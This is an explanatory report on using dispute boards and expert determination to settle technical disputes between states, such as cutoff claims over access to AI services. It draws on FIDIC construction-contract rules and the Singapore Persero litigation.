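# Dispute boards and expert determination for technical disputes between states

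## Technical disputes between states and the ways to settle them

Dispute boards and expert determination are two ways to decide a technical disagreement without a full trial. A dispute board consists of one or three independent people who serve under a contract, help the parties prevent disputes, and decide any that arise. In expert determination, the parties put a defined question to a specialist and agree beforehand to accept the answer. Both are familiar from large commercial contracts, and states have occasionally borrowed from them.

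Dispute boards and expert determination may be needed for a newer kind of dispute. Suppose one state, the host state, controls an advanced AI service and has promised another, the recipient state, that its banks, hospitals and cyber-defence agencies will be able to use it. The service then stops responding. The recipient state makes a cutoff claim, alleging that the host state withdrew access in breach of their agreement. The host state replies that a data centre failed, or that it suspended the service on security grounds, as the agreement permits. Arbitrators could decide who is right, but a full arbitration between states can take years, and the recipient state's agencies need the service within days.

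### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic gave European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model good at finding software flaws. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* (2026). The order also covered Fable 5, a related model for general use, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners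 use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

As far as the public record shows, no foreign government had a treaty promise to rely on, so none had a claim to bring. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a London defence institute, asked who sets the tiers of access to such models, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The answers have remained unclear. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for American models that same month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. But in October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that Washington had still not published its framework for advanced models,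 and that it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing them with other governments.

### AI access guarantees and escrowed weights

An AI access guarantee is a promise by one or more states that another state will be able to use specified AI models or computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments without leading domestic AI companies negotiate such guarantees, modelled on those for energy and defence supply, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends that middle powers spread the risk over several import deals and keep some less advanced capability at home. States can also offer guarantees in exchange for other commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats a share in the benefits of AI as a reason for states to sign a safety treaty, and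 *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also lists cooperation on AI governance as a motive for sharing. If a state accepted limits on its own AI work in return for access, a cutoff threatens the whole agreement.

How easily the host can break the promise depends on how it delivers the service. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to deliver it. Users in the recipient state can have their software send requests to the model over a connection called an API, or the host can transfer the model to a licensed body in that state, which then serves local users. Whoever runs the API can close it in minutes, but a transferred model is much harder to take back, so hosts will be more reluctant to transfer one.

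Escrowed weights are a compromise between these. A third party holds a copy of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, and releases it if agreed conditions are met. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers escrow as a way for the United States to back its commitments with a deposit it could lose, warns that a state with powerful AI might steal the deposit back. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting a model's weights and giving each founding member a part, which would make a quiet seizure harder. A copy is also useless without machines to run it on, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more specialised processors for its open model Kimi K3. Finally, somebody has to decide quickly, and over the host's objection, whether the conditions for release have been met.

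### Four kinds of question

A dispute is technical when its outcome depends mainly on how some system behaved and why. Hardly any dispute is purely technical. A cutoff claim, for example, is likely to raise questions of fact, engineering judgment, treaty interpretation and policy, which require different people to answer them.

Questions of fact concern what happened, such as whether requests from the recipient state failed, at what hour the failures began, and whether requests from elsewhere failed too. Good logs should settle most of these questions. In June 2026 nobody had to investigate, because Anthropic announced the shutdown itself.

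Some technical disputes require engineering judgment because competent people can look at the same logs and disagree about the cause of a failure, the severity of a flaw, or whether a narrower fix would have worked. The June order was apparently based on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying on press and legal reports, say the bypass exposed an ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it produced a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. These accounts conflict unless they describe different demonstrations. The government's letter contained no technical details, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's account. A few specialists with access to the demonstration could probably have determined which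 description fitted it.

Whether the agreement allows what the host did is a question of treaty interpretation, which computer science cannot answer. The parties may disagree about whether "access" means access to a named model or to any model of similar ability, or whether a model that comes back with tighter safeguards, as Fable 5 did, is still the one the host promised. American export law raised a similar question in June, because US practice had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of US software as an export.

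Policy questions are about what a government ought to do, given the facts and the law. Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Officials may have thought the risk too great anyway. According to the commentary on *Article 33* (dispute settlement) of the UN Watercourses Convention, a 1997 treaty on shared rivers, a dispute is "justiciable" if there is a specific disagreement that a court or tribunal can resolve by applying rules of law. How much risk to tolerate is usually not justiciable unless the treaty sets a rule for it, for instance by listing the grounds on which the host may suspend service.

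In practice, a host state that says "We had to suspend the service" makes four claims at once: that a threat existed, that it was serious, that the agreement covers it, and that the host was right to put its own security first. Separating these claims takes some effort, and a host state with a weak technical case has an incentive not to. Still, settling the facts often does much to resolve the dispute. In a 1996 United Nations debate on the draft rivers treaty, one delegate said that resolving questions of fact was central to an equitable settlement in such a technical area.

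### Six forms of outside help

States that cannot settle a disagreement by talking can bring in a third party in several ways. The table gives the usual position for each, though the parties can change most of it by agreement.

| Form | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Is it final? | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | A commission that the states set up for the case | No, unless the states agree that it will | No | Nothing; it reports facts and may recommend a solution |
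| Conciliation | A conciliator or a small commission | No | No | Nothing; it proposes terms of settlement |
| Dispute board | One or three independent people, often in place from the start of a project | A decision binds at once; a recommendation does not | Only if neither party objects in time | What the contract allows, typically payment or extra time |
| Expert determination | A specialist in the subject | Yes | Normally yes | An answer to the defined question, and little else |
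| Arbitration | Arbitrators whom the parties choose | Yes | Yes, apart from narrow grounds for annulment or revision | Compensation, performance of a duty, interim measures |
| Court | Permanent judges; between states, usually the International Court of Justice | Yes | Yes at the International Court of Justice, which allows no appeal | Compensation, an end to a breach, interim measures |

The 1907 Hague Convention already provided for fact-finding between states. Under it, a commission of inquiry clarifies disputed facts through impartial investigation, and the two states decide by special agreement which facts it examines and what powers it has. The UN Watercourses Convention goes further. According to the commentary on that convention, its fact-finding commission sets its own procedure, and the states must give it the information it needs and let it into their territory. The commission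 then adopts a report by majority vote, with its findings and any recommendation it considers equitable. The states must consider the recommendation in good faith but do not have to follow it. The commentary acknowledges that this process is close to conciliation.

The labels are used loosely elsewhere too. The same commentary lists a "difference" between India and Pakistan under the Indus Waters Treaty among the significant recent uses of fact-finding. That treaty's Neutral Expert, the engineer who decides listed technical differences, gives binding decisions, so the procedure is much closer to expert determination. It is safer to classify a procedure by what its treaty provides under each column of the table than by its name.

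Dispute boards differ from the other methods mainly in timing. A mediator or arbitrator normally arrives after a dispute has started. Mante, in *FIDIC, NEC and the dispute board concept* (2024), considers the board's "standing" nature its distinctive feature. The parties appoint it when the project begins, before any dispute arises, and it follows the work until completion. The early American boards only made recommendations. Binding decisions came later, largely through the World Bank and FIDIC, the engineers' federation that publishes widely used construction contracts. A standing board has a fairly clear advantage for an AI service, since its members would already know what normal operation looked like when it stopped.

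### Binding and final

A decision is binding if the parties must obey it now, and final if nobody can reopen the merits later. An arbitral award is normally both, and a conciliator's proposal is neither.

A decision can be binding without being final. Gould's *Enforcing a Dispute Board's decision* gives the example of FIDIC's 1999 construction contract, under which the parties must promptly carry out a board's decision "unless and until" a settlement or an arbitral award revises it. A party that objects has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction, which keeps the decision open to challenge but does not suspend the duty to comply. If neither party sends one, the decision becomes final as well. Courts' interim measures, which preserve the parties' positions until judgment, work similarly. The International Court of Justice held in the LaGrand case in 2001 that its interim measures bind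 states, even though its judgment may go against the state that obtained them.

Drafters can also make the effect of a board's conclusion depend on whether the parties object in time. Under the dispute board rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, as Gould describes them, parties must comply with an adjudication board's decision immediately, and the decision can become final if neither party objects. They must comply with a review board's recommendation only if neither of them rejects it in time.

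The separation matters for a cutoff claim because it lets a panel decide quickly without being certain. A panel whose decision is final will want full pleadings, witnesses and months of argument, but if a tribunal can correct the decision later, the panel can reasonably act in weeks on the evidence it has. The drawback is that a party may have to obey a mistaken decision for a while. This is tolerable in a dispute over money, since the party that was paid can return it with interest. It is less tolerable in a dispute over access to a powerful model, because a host state cannot undo what the recipient did with the model in the meantime, and a recipient cannot recover the months it went without access.

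A decision can be binding even if no one will enforce it. Gould stresses that a construction board's decision is not an arbitral award, so the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce foreign awards, does not apply to it. A party that ignores the board's decision breaches the contract, and the other party has to go to arbitration over the breach.

### Why states have to agree first

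No international court or tribunal can decide a case against a state that has not consented, and consent to one procedure does not extend to another. A company, by contrast, can be taken to court without its consent. Its contract may add a dispute board or an arbitration clause, but a national legal system still has power over the company and its assets.

Under Article 37 of the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, in the text from the Centre for International Law, states that resort to arbitration undertake to submit in good faith to the award. By contrast, Article 35 limits a commission of inquiry to a statement of facts and leaves the states free to decide what effect to give it.

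States are reluctant to consent to binding dispute settlement. The delegate in the United Nations debate said that under recent environmental treaties, states used the International Court of Justice, arbitration or some other method if they had agreed to it on joining, and otherwise fell back on non-binding conciliation. The UN Watercourses Convention is similar. Two states go to arbitration or the Court if they both agree to. Unless both have accepted something stronger by declaration, one state acting alone can insist only on fact-finding, and only after six months of failed negotiation. *Some Reflections on Peaceful Means for the Settlement of Inter-State Disputes* makes the same point about the draft, which committed states only to information and consultation, negotiation, and a fact-finding commission. Water is about as vital an interest as a state has, and a global treaty on it required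 no more than this. A government that regards its AI models as a security asset probably would not accept much more.

Consent is even harder to obtain once a dispute has begun. When the service is off, the host state gains from delay and has little reason to accept a fast procedure it never agreed to. The original guarantee therefore has to contain the clause, along with a way to fill the panel's seats if one side refuses to appoint anyone. Construction contracts have come to include such a mechanism; Mante notes that FIDIC's 1999 forms have default provisions for parties that fail or refuse to appoint. The consent also has to cover the right questions. A panel's competence, the range of questions it may decide, comes entirely from the agreement, and a state that loses on a point outside that range has a defensible reason to ignore the result.

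Unlike a river dispute, a dispute over an AI service would involve a private company that runs the service and holds the logs, while the host state signs the guarantee. In June 2026 the government gave the order and Anthropic carried it out, and each knew things the other did not. A company that has not signed the guarantee has no obligation to a panel of foreign experts, so the host state would have to promise to obtain the company's records and have the power under its own law to do so.

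## How standing dispute boards work under FIDIC construction contracts

The parties to a construction contract accept a dispute board when they sign, so neither has to consent again when a dispute arises. Contractors and employers (the clients who commission the works) have used boards for about fifty years, and the rules on appointment, evidence and deadlines are now detailed enough for states to borrow from.

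### From a Colorado tunnel to the 2017 contracts

The first formal board was probably the one for the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, for which contractors bid in August 1975. The first bore had gone so badly that the state highways department paid about $50 million on claims (Glover, *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, 2025). For the second, two engineers and a lawyer sat as a review board that could make recommendations. The lawyer, Palmer King, later wrote that the board went more than two years without any problems. The project had four small claims, the largest for $550,000. This single case is weak evidence that boards work, because both sides were anxious not to repeat the first bore and might have behaved better anyway.

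Under clause 67 of the 1987 Red Book, FIDIC's contract for civil engineering works, the engineer hired by the employer to administer the project also made the first decision on disputes between the employer and the contractor. The law firm Fenwick Elliott's *Enforcement of DAB decisions under the 1999 FIDIC* explains that the 1999 contracts gave that decision to a board. A board is attractive because the employer pays the engineer and many disputes concern the engineer's own instructions.

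FIDIC introduced a board in a design-and-build contract in 1995 and in a supplement to the Red Book in 1996, according to its practice note *Dispute Avoidance* (2023). In 1999, only the Red Book had a standing board. Under FIDIC's contracts for plant and for turnkey projects, the parties formed a board after a dispute arose. The 2017 editions of all three contracts require a standing board and call it a Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board (DAAB) instead of a Dispute Adjudication Board (DAB).

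Development banks, which finance many large public works, helped to spread the model. With FIDIC, they produced a version of the Red Book for the projects they fund, first published in 2005, that includes a board. The World Bank now also requires a standing board to be appointed before work can start, which gives a contractor or ministry a strong reason not to delay the appointment. An AI access guarantee could do the same by entering into force only when the panel's members have been appointed.

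### Choosing, paying and removing members

Under FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), the current Red Book, the parties appoint the board within 28 days after the contractor receives the letter of acceptance, unless they have set another period. The board has three members by default. Each party selects one, subject to the other's agreement, and the parties then consult those two and agree on a chair. All the names come from a list in the contract, and each member signs an agreement with both parties.

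A reluctant party can delay the board's appointment but cannot easily stop it. If the parties fail to agree on a member, or one of them refuses to sign the agreement with that member, either can ask an outside official to make the appointment. Under amendments from FIDIC (2022), in force since January 2023, that official is FIDIC's President or the President's nominee, who may choose someone not on the contract's list and also sets the fees. The contract then treats the reluctant party as having signed.

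Members receive a monthly retainer for staying available and following the project, and a daily fee for visits, hearings, travel and writing decisions. The contractor pays the invoices and recovers half from the employer. If the contractor does not pay, the employer must. Members can suspend their work or resign if an invoice is still unpaid after 56 days, and the board may withhold a decision until it receives overdue fees. Either party can therefore keep the board working by temporarily paying the whole bill.

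The independence rules bar members from having a financial interest in either party, or in the project beyond their fees. Members must disclose past relationships with the parties' staff, including service on boards for other projects. While they serve, they cannot discuss future jobs with either party unless everybody agrees. A member cannot later sit as an arbitrator under the same contract or give evidence in an arbitration about the dispute. The parties cannot hold members liable for their work except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence.

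The 2017 text also excluded anyone who had worked for either party in the previous ten years. FIDIC's amendments cut this to five years and allow exceptions if the candidate discloses them before the parties sign. Even a five-year exclusion might be hard to apply to AI, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have recently worked for the few companies that build them.

The parties can dismiss a member only jointly, on 42 days' notice. A party that doubts a member's independence has seven days from learning the facts to object. If the member's answer does not satisfy the party, it can take the challenge to the International Chamber of Commerce. The board's work and deadlines continue during the challenge, but if the challenge succeeds, any decision the board made after it began is void. A member who resigns during a dispute normally has to stay until the board has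 decided it. If a member leaves earlier, for instance through illness, the full period for the decision restarts once a replacement joins.

### What the board does between disputes

A standing board has no disputes to decide for much of its term. It meets the parties and visits the site at least every 140 days, and normally no more often than every 70. The engineer attends, and the board writes a report within a week. Glover cites experience in Florida suggesting that monthly meetings may work better for the first six months. Between visits the members read progress reports, work programmes, the engineer's instructions, payment certificates and correspondence. Each party must copy the other on anything it sends to the board.

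Either party can also request an urgent meeting. If the board agrees that the matter is urgent, its members try to meet the parties online within three days of the request and, if a visit is necessary, to reach the site within another 14 days. This is the closest FIDIC's rules come to the speed that a cutoff claim would need.

The board can give informal advice on a disagreement before it becomes a dispute if both parties ask, and it may suggest that they do so. The 1999 Red Book provided for an "opinion" at the parties' joint request, and the 2017 wording covers informal assistance of any kind. Both parties normally have to be present. Neither has to follow the advice, and the board may decide differently if the matter comes back to it as a formal dispute.

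A board may prevent disputes without giving any advice. In the foreword to FIDIC's practice note, the engineer and arbitrator Nael Bunni recalls serving as standing arbitrator on a large project in Dublin in the 1990s. Bunni attended the monthly meetings, collected a retainer and never received a case. The parties later said they had had many disputes but settled each one because they were fairly sure how Bunni would have decided it. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what King reported from Colorado.

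A board that advises the parties may later have to decide a dispute that its advice affected. In HKA's *DAABs*, a guide from a construction consultancy, Franco Mastrandrea gives the example of a half-finished building that leaks. The employer blames the workmanship and the contractor blames the design. The board suggests changes to the remaining work, the parties adopt them, and the building still leaks. When the board later decides who must pay, part of the cost to the losing party may come from following the board's suggestion. Mastrandrea would let boards give views on what the contract means, but otherwise mostly ask the parties whether they have considered particular points, and stay out of design, safety and management.

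The law firm Fenwick Elliott's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure* raises the related objection that a mediator learns things in confidence that an adjudicator should not know. In one English case, the judge found apparent bias because the adjudicator had also acted as mediator and knew of settlement offers. FIDIC's rule that both parties attend partly solves this problem because neither can brief the board in private. The rule does not help a party that makes an offer in front of the board and later regrets it.

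Government bodies may find informal advice hard to use. The obstacles FIDIC lists include audit pressure on officials, who may feel unable to settle without a final award or judgment, and internal procedures that forbid them to admit or agree to anything. Officials who had just suspended an AI service on security grounds would probably be at least as cautious.

### From claim to arbitration

Under the 2017 Red Book, a party that wants more money or time must notify the engineer within 28 days after it became aware, or should have become aware, of the event behind the claim. A party that misses the deadline normally loses the claim, unless the engineer or a later decision-maker accepts its reasons for being late. The fully detailed claim, with its legal basis, records and amounts, is due within 84 days of the same starting date. In the 1999 edition, the strict 28-day limit applied only to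 contractors, and the detailed claim was due within 42 days.

The engineer deals with the claim next, under clause 3.7. The engineer generally acts for the employer but must be neutral at this stage, and does not need the employer's permission to make a determination. The engineer has 42 days to help the parties agree and, if they do not, another 42 days to give a determination with reasons. If the engineer stays silent, the claim counts as rejected. The 1999 contracts gave the engineer a single period of 42 days to consult and decide.

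A determination binds the parties at once and becomes final unless one of them sends a notice of dissatisfaction within 28 days. Under the 1999 contracts, it did not become final. After the notice, either party has 42 days to refer the dispute to the board, a limit that the law firm Gowling WLG notes is also new. If neither does, the notice lapses, which presumably leaves the determination final. Since 2023, parties have been able to take some disputes to the board without this notice, including those over certain unpaid sums and contested notices of termination.

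Under Clause 21, as in the 1999 edition, the board has 84 days from the referral to issue a written decision with reasons, unless the parties agree to a different period proposed by the board. The board can investigate on its own initiative, use its members' specialist knowledge, and hire experts if the parties agree. It can rule on its own competence, order interim measures, and proceed without a party that stays away. The members try to be unanimous, but a majority is enough. Meanwhile, both parties must keep performing the contract and give the board the information and site access it requires.

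As in the 1999 edition, the decision binds the parties at once and becomes final unless either party sends a notice of dissatisfaction within 28 days. If the board misses its deadline, either party has 28 days to send the notice. The parties are then supposed to try to settle, but either can begin arbitration from the 28th day after the notice, even if neither has tried to settle. Under the 1999 edition, they had to wait 56 days. The arbitrators can reopen a decision that is not yet final and hear evidence that the board never saw.

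Suppose that a contractor digging foundations strikes unexpected rock on Monday 5 January 2026, and that everybody uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor finds the rock | | 5 January 2026 |
| Notice of claim | 28 days after the discovery | 2 February 2026 |
| Fully detailed claim | 84 days after the discovery | 30 March 2026 |
| End of the engineer's consultation | 42 days | 11 May 2026 |
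| Engineer's determination | 42 days | 22 June 2026 |
| Notice of dissatisfaction with the determination | 28 days | 20 July 2026 |
| Referral to the board | 42 days | 31 August 2026 |
| Board's decision | 84 days | 23 November 2026 |
| Notice of dissatisfaction with the decision | 28 days | 21 December 2026 |
| First day on which arbitration can begin | 28th day after the notice | 18 January 2027 |

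The whole sequence takes 378 days. If the contractor filed the detailed claim on the first day and sent each notice and the referral without delay, arbitration could begin after 196 days, even if the engineer and the board used all the time they are allowed.

The process is slower under FIDIC's 2017 contracts than under the 1999 ones. If the contractor takes the full time for the detailed claim and for objecting to the board's decision, but refers the dispute to the board on the day of the engineer's determination, the periods add up to 308 days under the 2017 contracts, compared with 252 under the 1999 contracts. Fenwick Elliott says that the 2017 contracts keep the 42-day period for the detailed claim, and that a notice of dissatisfaction lapses if nobody starts arbitration within 182 days. FIDIC's published text allows 84 days for the detailed claim and contains no such rule on lapsing.

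Even 196 days would be far too long for a hospital that has lost its AI service. But these periods suit claims about money and delay, which require the parties to assemble months of invoices and schedules. Proving whether a service is running, and what stopped it, should require far fewer documents. An AI access guarantee would also have no obvious counterpart to the engineer, so its drafters could skip that stage and send the claim straight to the panel.

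### Standing boards and boards formed after a dispute

Instead of a standing board, the parties can form an ad hoc board once they have a dispute. This costs nothing if no dispute arises, but otherwise the parties have to set up the board when they are least likely to cooperate. Fenwick Elliott describes a Swiss case under the 1999 wording in which the contractor spent more than 18 months trying to get a board in place before the court let it go to arbitration without one. In a case on the same wording, an English court would not let a claim proceed until the parties had completed the board procedure. Under the 2017 contracts, a party can go directly to arbitration if no board is in place. This avoids the deadlock, but the party loses the quick decision a board is meant to give.

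An ad hoc board also has to learn about the project from documents the parties selected for the dispute, whereas a standing board can start work on the day of the referral.

The parties pay the members of a standing board a retainer even if the board never decides a dispute. Glover, a former president of the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes boards, reports figures from two surveys. One, conducted for the foundation, covered 231 projects and put the direct cost at between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the final contract amount, shared equally between the parties. On a $200 million contract, that is $100,000 to $1 million in total. In the other, a larger survey by King's College London in 2024, half of the organisations that use boards put the usual cost at up to 0.5 per cent of project costs, and another 29 per cent put it between 0.5 and 1 per cent. Glover concludes that boards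 cost no more than 0.5 per cent, but "usually less than 1 per cent" seems safer given the King's College answers.

Many parties still think this is too much. According to Gowling WLG, FIDIC regards referral to a board before arbitration as one of five principles that users should not alter. Yet a 2024 study of 454 projects, cited by Glover, found that users deleted or amended the board clause more often than any other. In the King's College survey, 86 per cent of the organisations that had considered and rejected a board mentioned cost. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that many Asian countries have too few available board members. Two governments could easily afford the fees, but they might well struggle to find three people who understand frontier AI and whom both trust.

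A standing board may also grow too close to the parties. Its members meet the same managers every few months for years, and they have a financial reason to keep both sides content, since the parties can jointly end their appointment and may consider them for other projects. Even so, California's boards apparently split the difference fairly seldom, dividing the result on 15 per cent of 1,182 issues, according to the state's transport department. The members of an ad hoc board have less time to form attachments, but the parties choose them knowing what the dispute is about, and can pick people likely to favour their side.

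## Decisions that bind before they are final

A party that loses before a dispute board can send a notice of dissatisfaction and go to arbitration, but under FIDIC's contracts it has to carry out the decision in the meantime. This rule is known as "comply now, arbitrate later", or usually "pay now, argue later" when the decision is about money. It can be hard to enforce. An Indonesian gas company still had not paid US$17.3 million six and a half years after a board ordered it to.

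### Who gains from delay

While a dispute lasts, one side usually holds the thing in dispute. In construction this is normally the employer, because the contractor buys materials and pays workers before it is paid. The Singapore High Court explained in *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation (Indonesia)* (2014) that a payment dispute interrupts the contractor's cash flow, sometimes with permanent consequences, and that this gives the employer leverage in settlement talks. An employer that expects to lose the arbitration can still gain by waiting if the contractor needs cash badly enough to accept less.

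Dedezade, in *Enforcement of DAB decisions under the FIDIC 1999 Forms of Contract*, adds that an employer free to ignore the board has no reason to settle during the weeks the contract sets aside for it. Worse, as Nael Bunni has pointed out, the contractor may run out of money and have to abandon the arbitration before the tribunal can correct anything.

"Comply now, arbitrate later" puts the burden of waiting for a final decision on the party that lost before the board. The High Court thought that such a system needs quick and fairly cheap ways to get an interim ruling and to make the loser obey it, and that both sides must be free to reopen the merits afterwards. FIDIC's 1999 contracts clearly provided for interim rulings and for reopening the merits, but it was much less clear whether they provided a way to make the loser obey.

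When the loser refuses to comply with the board's decision, the parties have two disputes. The primary dispute is whether the board was right, for instance about whether the contractor did extra work and what it was worth. The secondary dispute is whether the loser obeyed the decision. Resolving the primary dispute may need months of engineering evidence, while the secondary one needs little more than the board's decision and a bank statement. If a tribunal does not separate the two, the employer can answer every demand for payment by arguing that the board was wrong, and the contractor has to win the whole case before it is paid.

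### The Persero litigation

In February 2006 PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (PGN), a listed company owned by the Indonesian state, hired CRW, a group of three Indonesian companies, to build a gas pipeline from South Sumatra to West Java. Their contract was a modified version of FIDIC's 1999 Red Book. They disagreed over 13 proposals for changed or additional work and took them to a dispute board with a single member. PGN accepted all the board's decisions except one, dated 25 November 2008, which awarded CRW US$17,298,834.57. PGN sent a notice of dissatisfaction within days (the judgments give three different dates for it), but it neither paid nor started an arbitration.

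CRW then ran into a gap in the contract. Clause 20.7 allowed a party to go straight to arbitration if the other side failed to comply with a decision that was "final and binding". It did not mention decisions that were binding but not final. CRW therefore lacked a clear remedy because PGN had objected to the decision, as a party refusing to pay is far more likely to do than not. Bunni had described this gap in 2005.

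| Date | Who decided | Result | Months since the board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2009 | First tribunal, by a majority | PGN must pay immediately | 12 |
| 20 July 2010 | High Court | Sets aside the first award | 20 |
| 13 July 2011 | Court of Appeal | Agrees with the High Court | 32 |
| 22 May 2013 | Second tribunal, by a majority | PGN must pay while the tribunal hears the merits | 54 |
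| 16 July 2014 | High Court | Upholds the second award | 68 |
| 27 May 2015 | Court of Appeal, by a majority | Agrees with the High Court | 78 |

In the first arbitration, CRW raised only the secondary dispute. Two of the three arbitrators held that the notice of dissatisfaction did not suspend PGN's duty to pay, and that PGN could start its own arbitration to challenge the amount. PGN's nominee dissented, arguing that the board had not applied Indonesian law, which governed the contract, and had awarded more than CRW claimed.

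The Singapore High Court set the award aside at PGN's request in *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2010), for two reasons. First, the contract allowed arbitration only of disputes that had first gone to the board, and nobody had asked the board whether PGN must pay at once. Second, even if the tribunal could hear that question, it could not turn a decision still open to challenge into a final award without examining the merits. The tribunal had noted that PGN was free to begin a separate arbitration, but the judge called this "cold comfort" to a company that already faced an enforceable judgment for the full sum.

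A year later, CRW lost its appeal. In *CRW Joint Operation v PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK* (2011), the Singapore Court of Appeal also found that the tribunal had denied PGN a real opportunity to defend itself. But the judges accepted that PGN had been obliged to pay all along, and they described how CRW could enforce payment. It could put both disputes before one tribunal, ask for an interim award ordering immediate payment, and then argue the merits. The judges took this approach from a 2001 arbitration in which a road contractor had enforced two of an engineer's decisions the same way.

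Seppälä (2011), in *Singapore Court Should Not Have Set Aside ICC Award*, called the first award "perfectly sound". Seppälä was not a neutral observer, having advised FIDIC's contracts committee and helped to draft the 1987 clause from which clause 20.7 descends. Still, Seppälä's account of the gap is plausible. FIDIC wrote the 1987 clause because contractors could enforce unchallenged decisions only in local courts. The drafters did not write down that a challenged decision could go to arbitration because they thought it was obvious.

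CRW followed the court's advice and began a new arbitration in October 2011. All three new arbitrators agreed that the board's decision bound PGN, and two of them ordered payment by an interim award. Singapore's arbitration statute makes every award final and forbids the tribunal to revise it. PGN now argued that an order to pay "pending" a decision on the merits was a provisional order that the statute did not allow. When the case reached the High Court in 2014, PGN's own lawyer conceded that the company was in breach of contract but argued that CRW had no lawful means of remedying the breach.

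The Singapore High Court disagreed. PGN should have paid promptly in 2008, whatever the tribunal eventually decided about the pipeline works. If the sum turned out to be too high, the final award could order CRW to refund the excess, and both awards would stand.

In *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015), two of the three judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the contract creates a separate duty to comply promptly with the board, and that the interim award had finally decided whether PGN owed that duty. Only its financial consequences were provisional. They also abandoned the court's 2011 view that both disputes had to go to the same tribunal. PGN's notice of dissatisfaction had covered both the amount and the duty to pay it immediately, so there was nothing to send back to the board. Sending it back could have taken another 168 days (84 for a decision,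 28 for a notice and 56 for settlement talks) to establish that a party must obey a decision it has already received. This reasoning suggests that the first tribunal had been right in November 2009, and that CRW took another five and a half years to regain the position it had then.

Chan Sek Keong, a former Chief Justice, dissented. He thought that the arbitration clause covered disputes about the pipeline works but not about the enforceability of the board's decision, and that the interim award was in substance provisional. The best evidence for the second point was that in September 2014 the tribunal had rejected two of the nine parts of CRW's claim, together worth US$3.68 million, and had written that this "revises" the interim award. The majority found the wording odd and gave it no weight. That may be right as a matter of law, but it apparently meant that CRW could collect all US$17.3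 million, at least until the tribunal had worked out the final accounts, even though the tribunal had already found that 21 per cent of it was not due.

Chan also doubted that CRW had needed arbitration. PGN's failure to pay was a clear breach of contract, and if PGN had assets in Singapore, CRW could have sued there in 2008 and probably won without a full trial. After the 2015 ruling, CRW still had to find assets to enforce against, perhaps in Indonesia, while the tribunal continued with the remaining seven parts of the claim.

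PGN's objections had some merit. The board was wrong about a fifth of the money, and it had drafted a witness statement for one of CRW's witnesses. The tribunal thought this inadvisable but found no collusion or bad faith. A party that must comply immediately will sometimes have to comply with decisions as flawed as this one, so it needs a real chance to have them reversed later.

### FIDIC's repair in 2017

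FIDIC had already closed the gap in 2008, in a new contract for projects that the contractor designs, builds and operates. In April 2013 it recommended similar wording for people still using the 1999 contracts. Clause 21.7 of the 2017 contracts makes this standard. If a party does not comply with a board decision, final or not, the other party can take the failure to arbitration without returning to the board or waiting for settlement talks. According to Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions*, the tribunal can order compliance through an interim or provisional measure or an award. If the decision is not yet final, the order must expressly reserve the parties' rights on the merits.

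This deals with most of what PGN argued. But a contract cannot change the law of the country where the winner wants to enforce the order. Fenwick Elliott expects challenges in many jurisdictions over whether local law supports such an award, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that some arbitration laws may require an award to be full or final. Courts elsewhere also do not have to follow Singapore's reading of the 1999 wording, which many existing contracts still contain. Dedezade thinks the length and detail of Chan's dissent make them less likely to do so.

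A contractor can also put pressure on an employer that ignores the board by slowing down or suspending the work, and eventually by terminating the contract. If the contractor ignores the board, the employer may be able to cash the performance security, a guarantee that the contractor's bank provides at the start. For countries where enforcement is doubtful, Reed Smith suggests a stricter rule under which a party's notice of dissatisfaction is valid only if that party has complied with the decision. A party that refused to pay would then lose its right to challenge the decision. The firm admits that parties are likely to resist this, since 28 days may be too short to comply.

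The 2017 contracts also protect a party that pays and later wins in arbitration. Under clause 21.4, the money is due immediately, but the board can require the recipient to provide security for it, typically a bank guarantee. The board can do this only if a party asks and the board has reasonable grounds to believe that the recipient could not repay the money if arbitrators reversed the decision. A notice of dissatisfaction from the paying party is not sufficient grounds.

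Reed Smith mentions another option, having a worried employer pay into an escrow account. This protects the money, but the contractor might go bankrupt waiting for it. Requiring security from the contractor avoids this problem because the contractor still gets the cash, though a bank may refuse to guarantee a contractor that is already in financial trouble.

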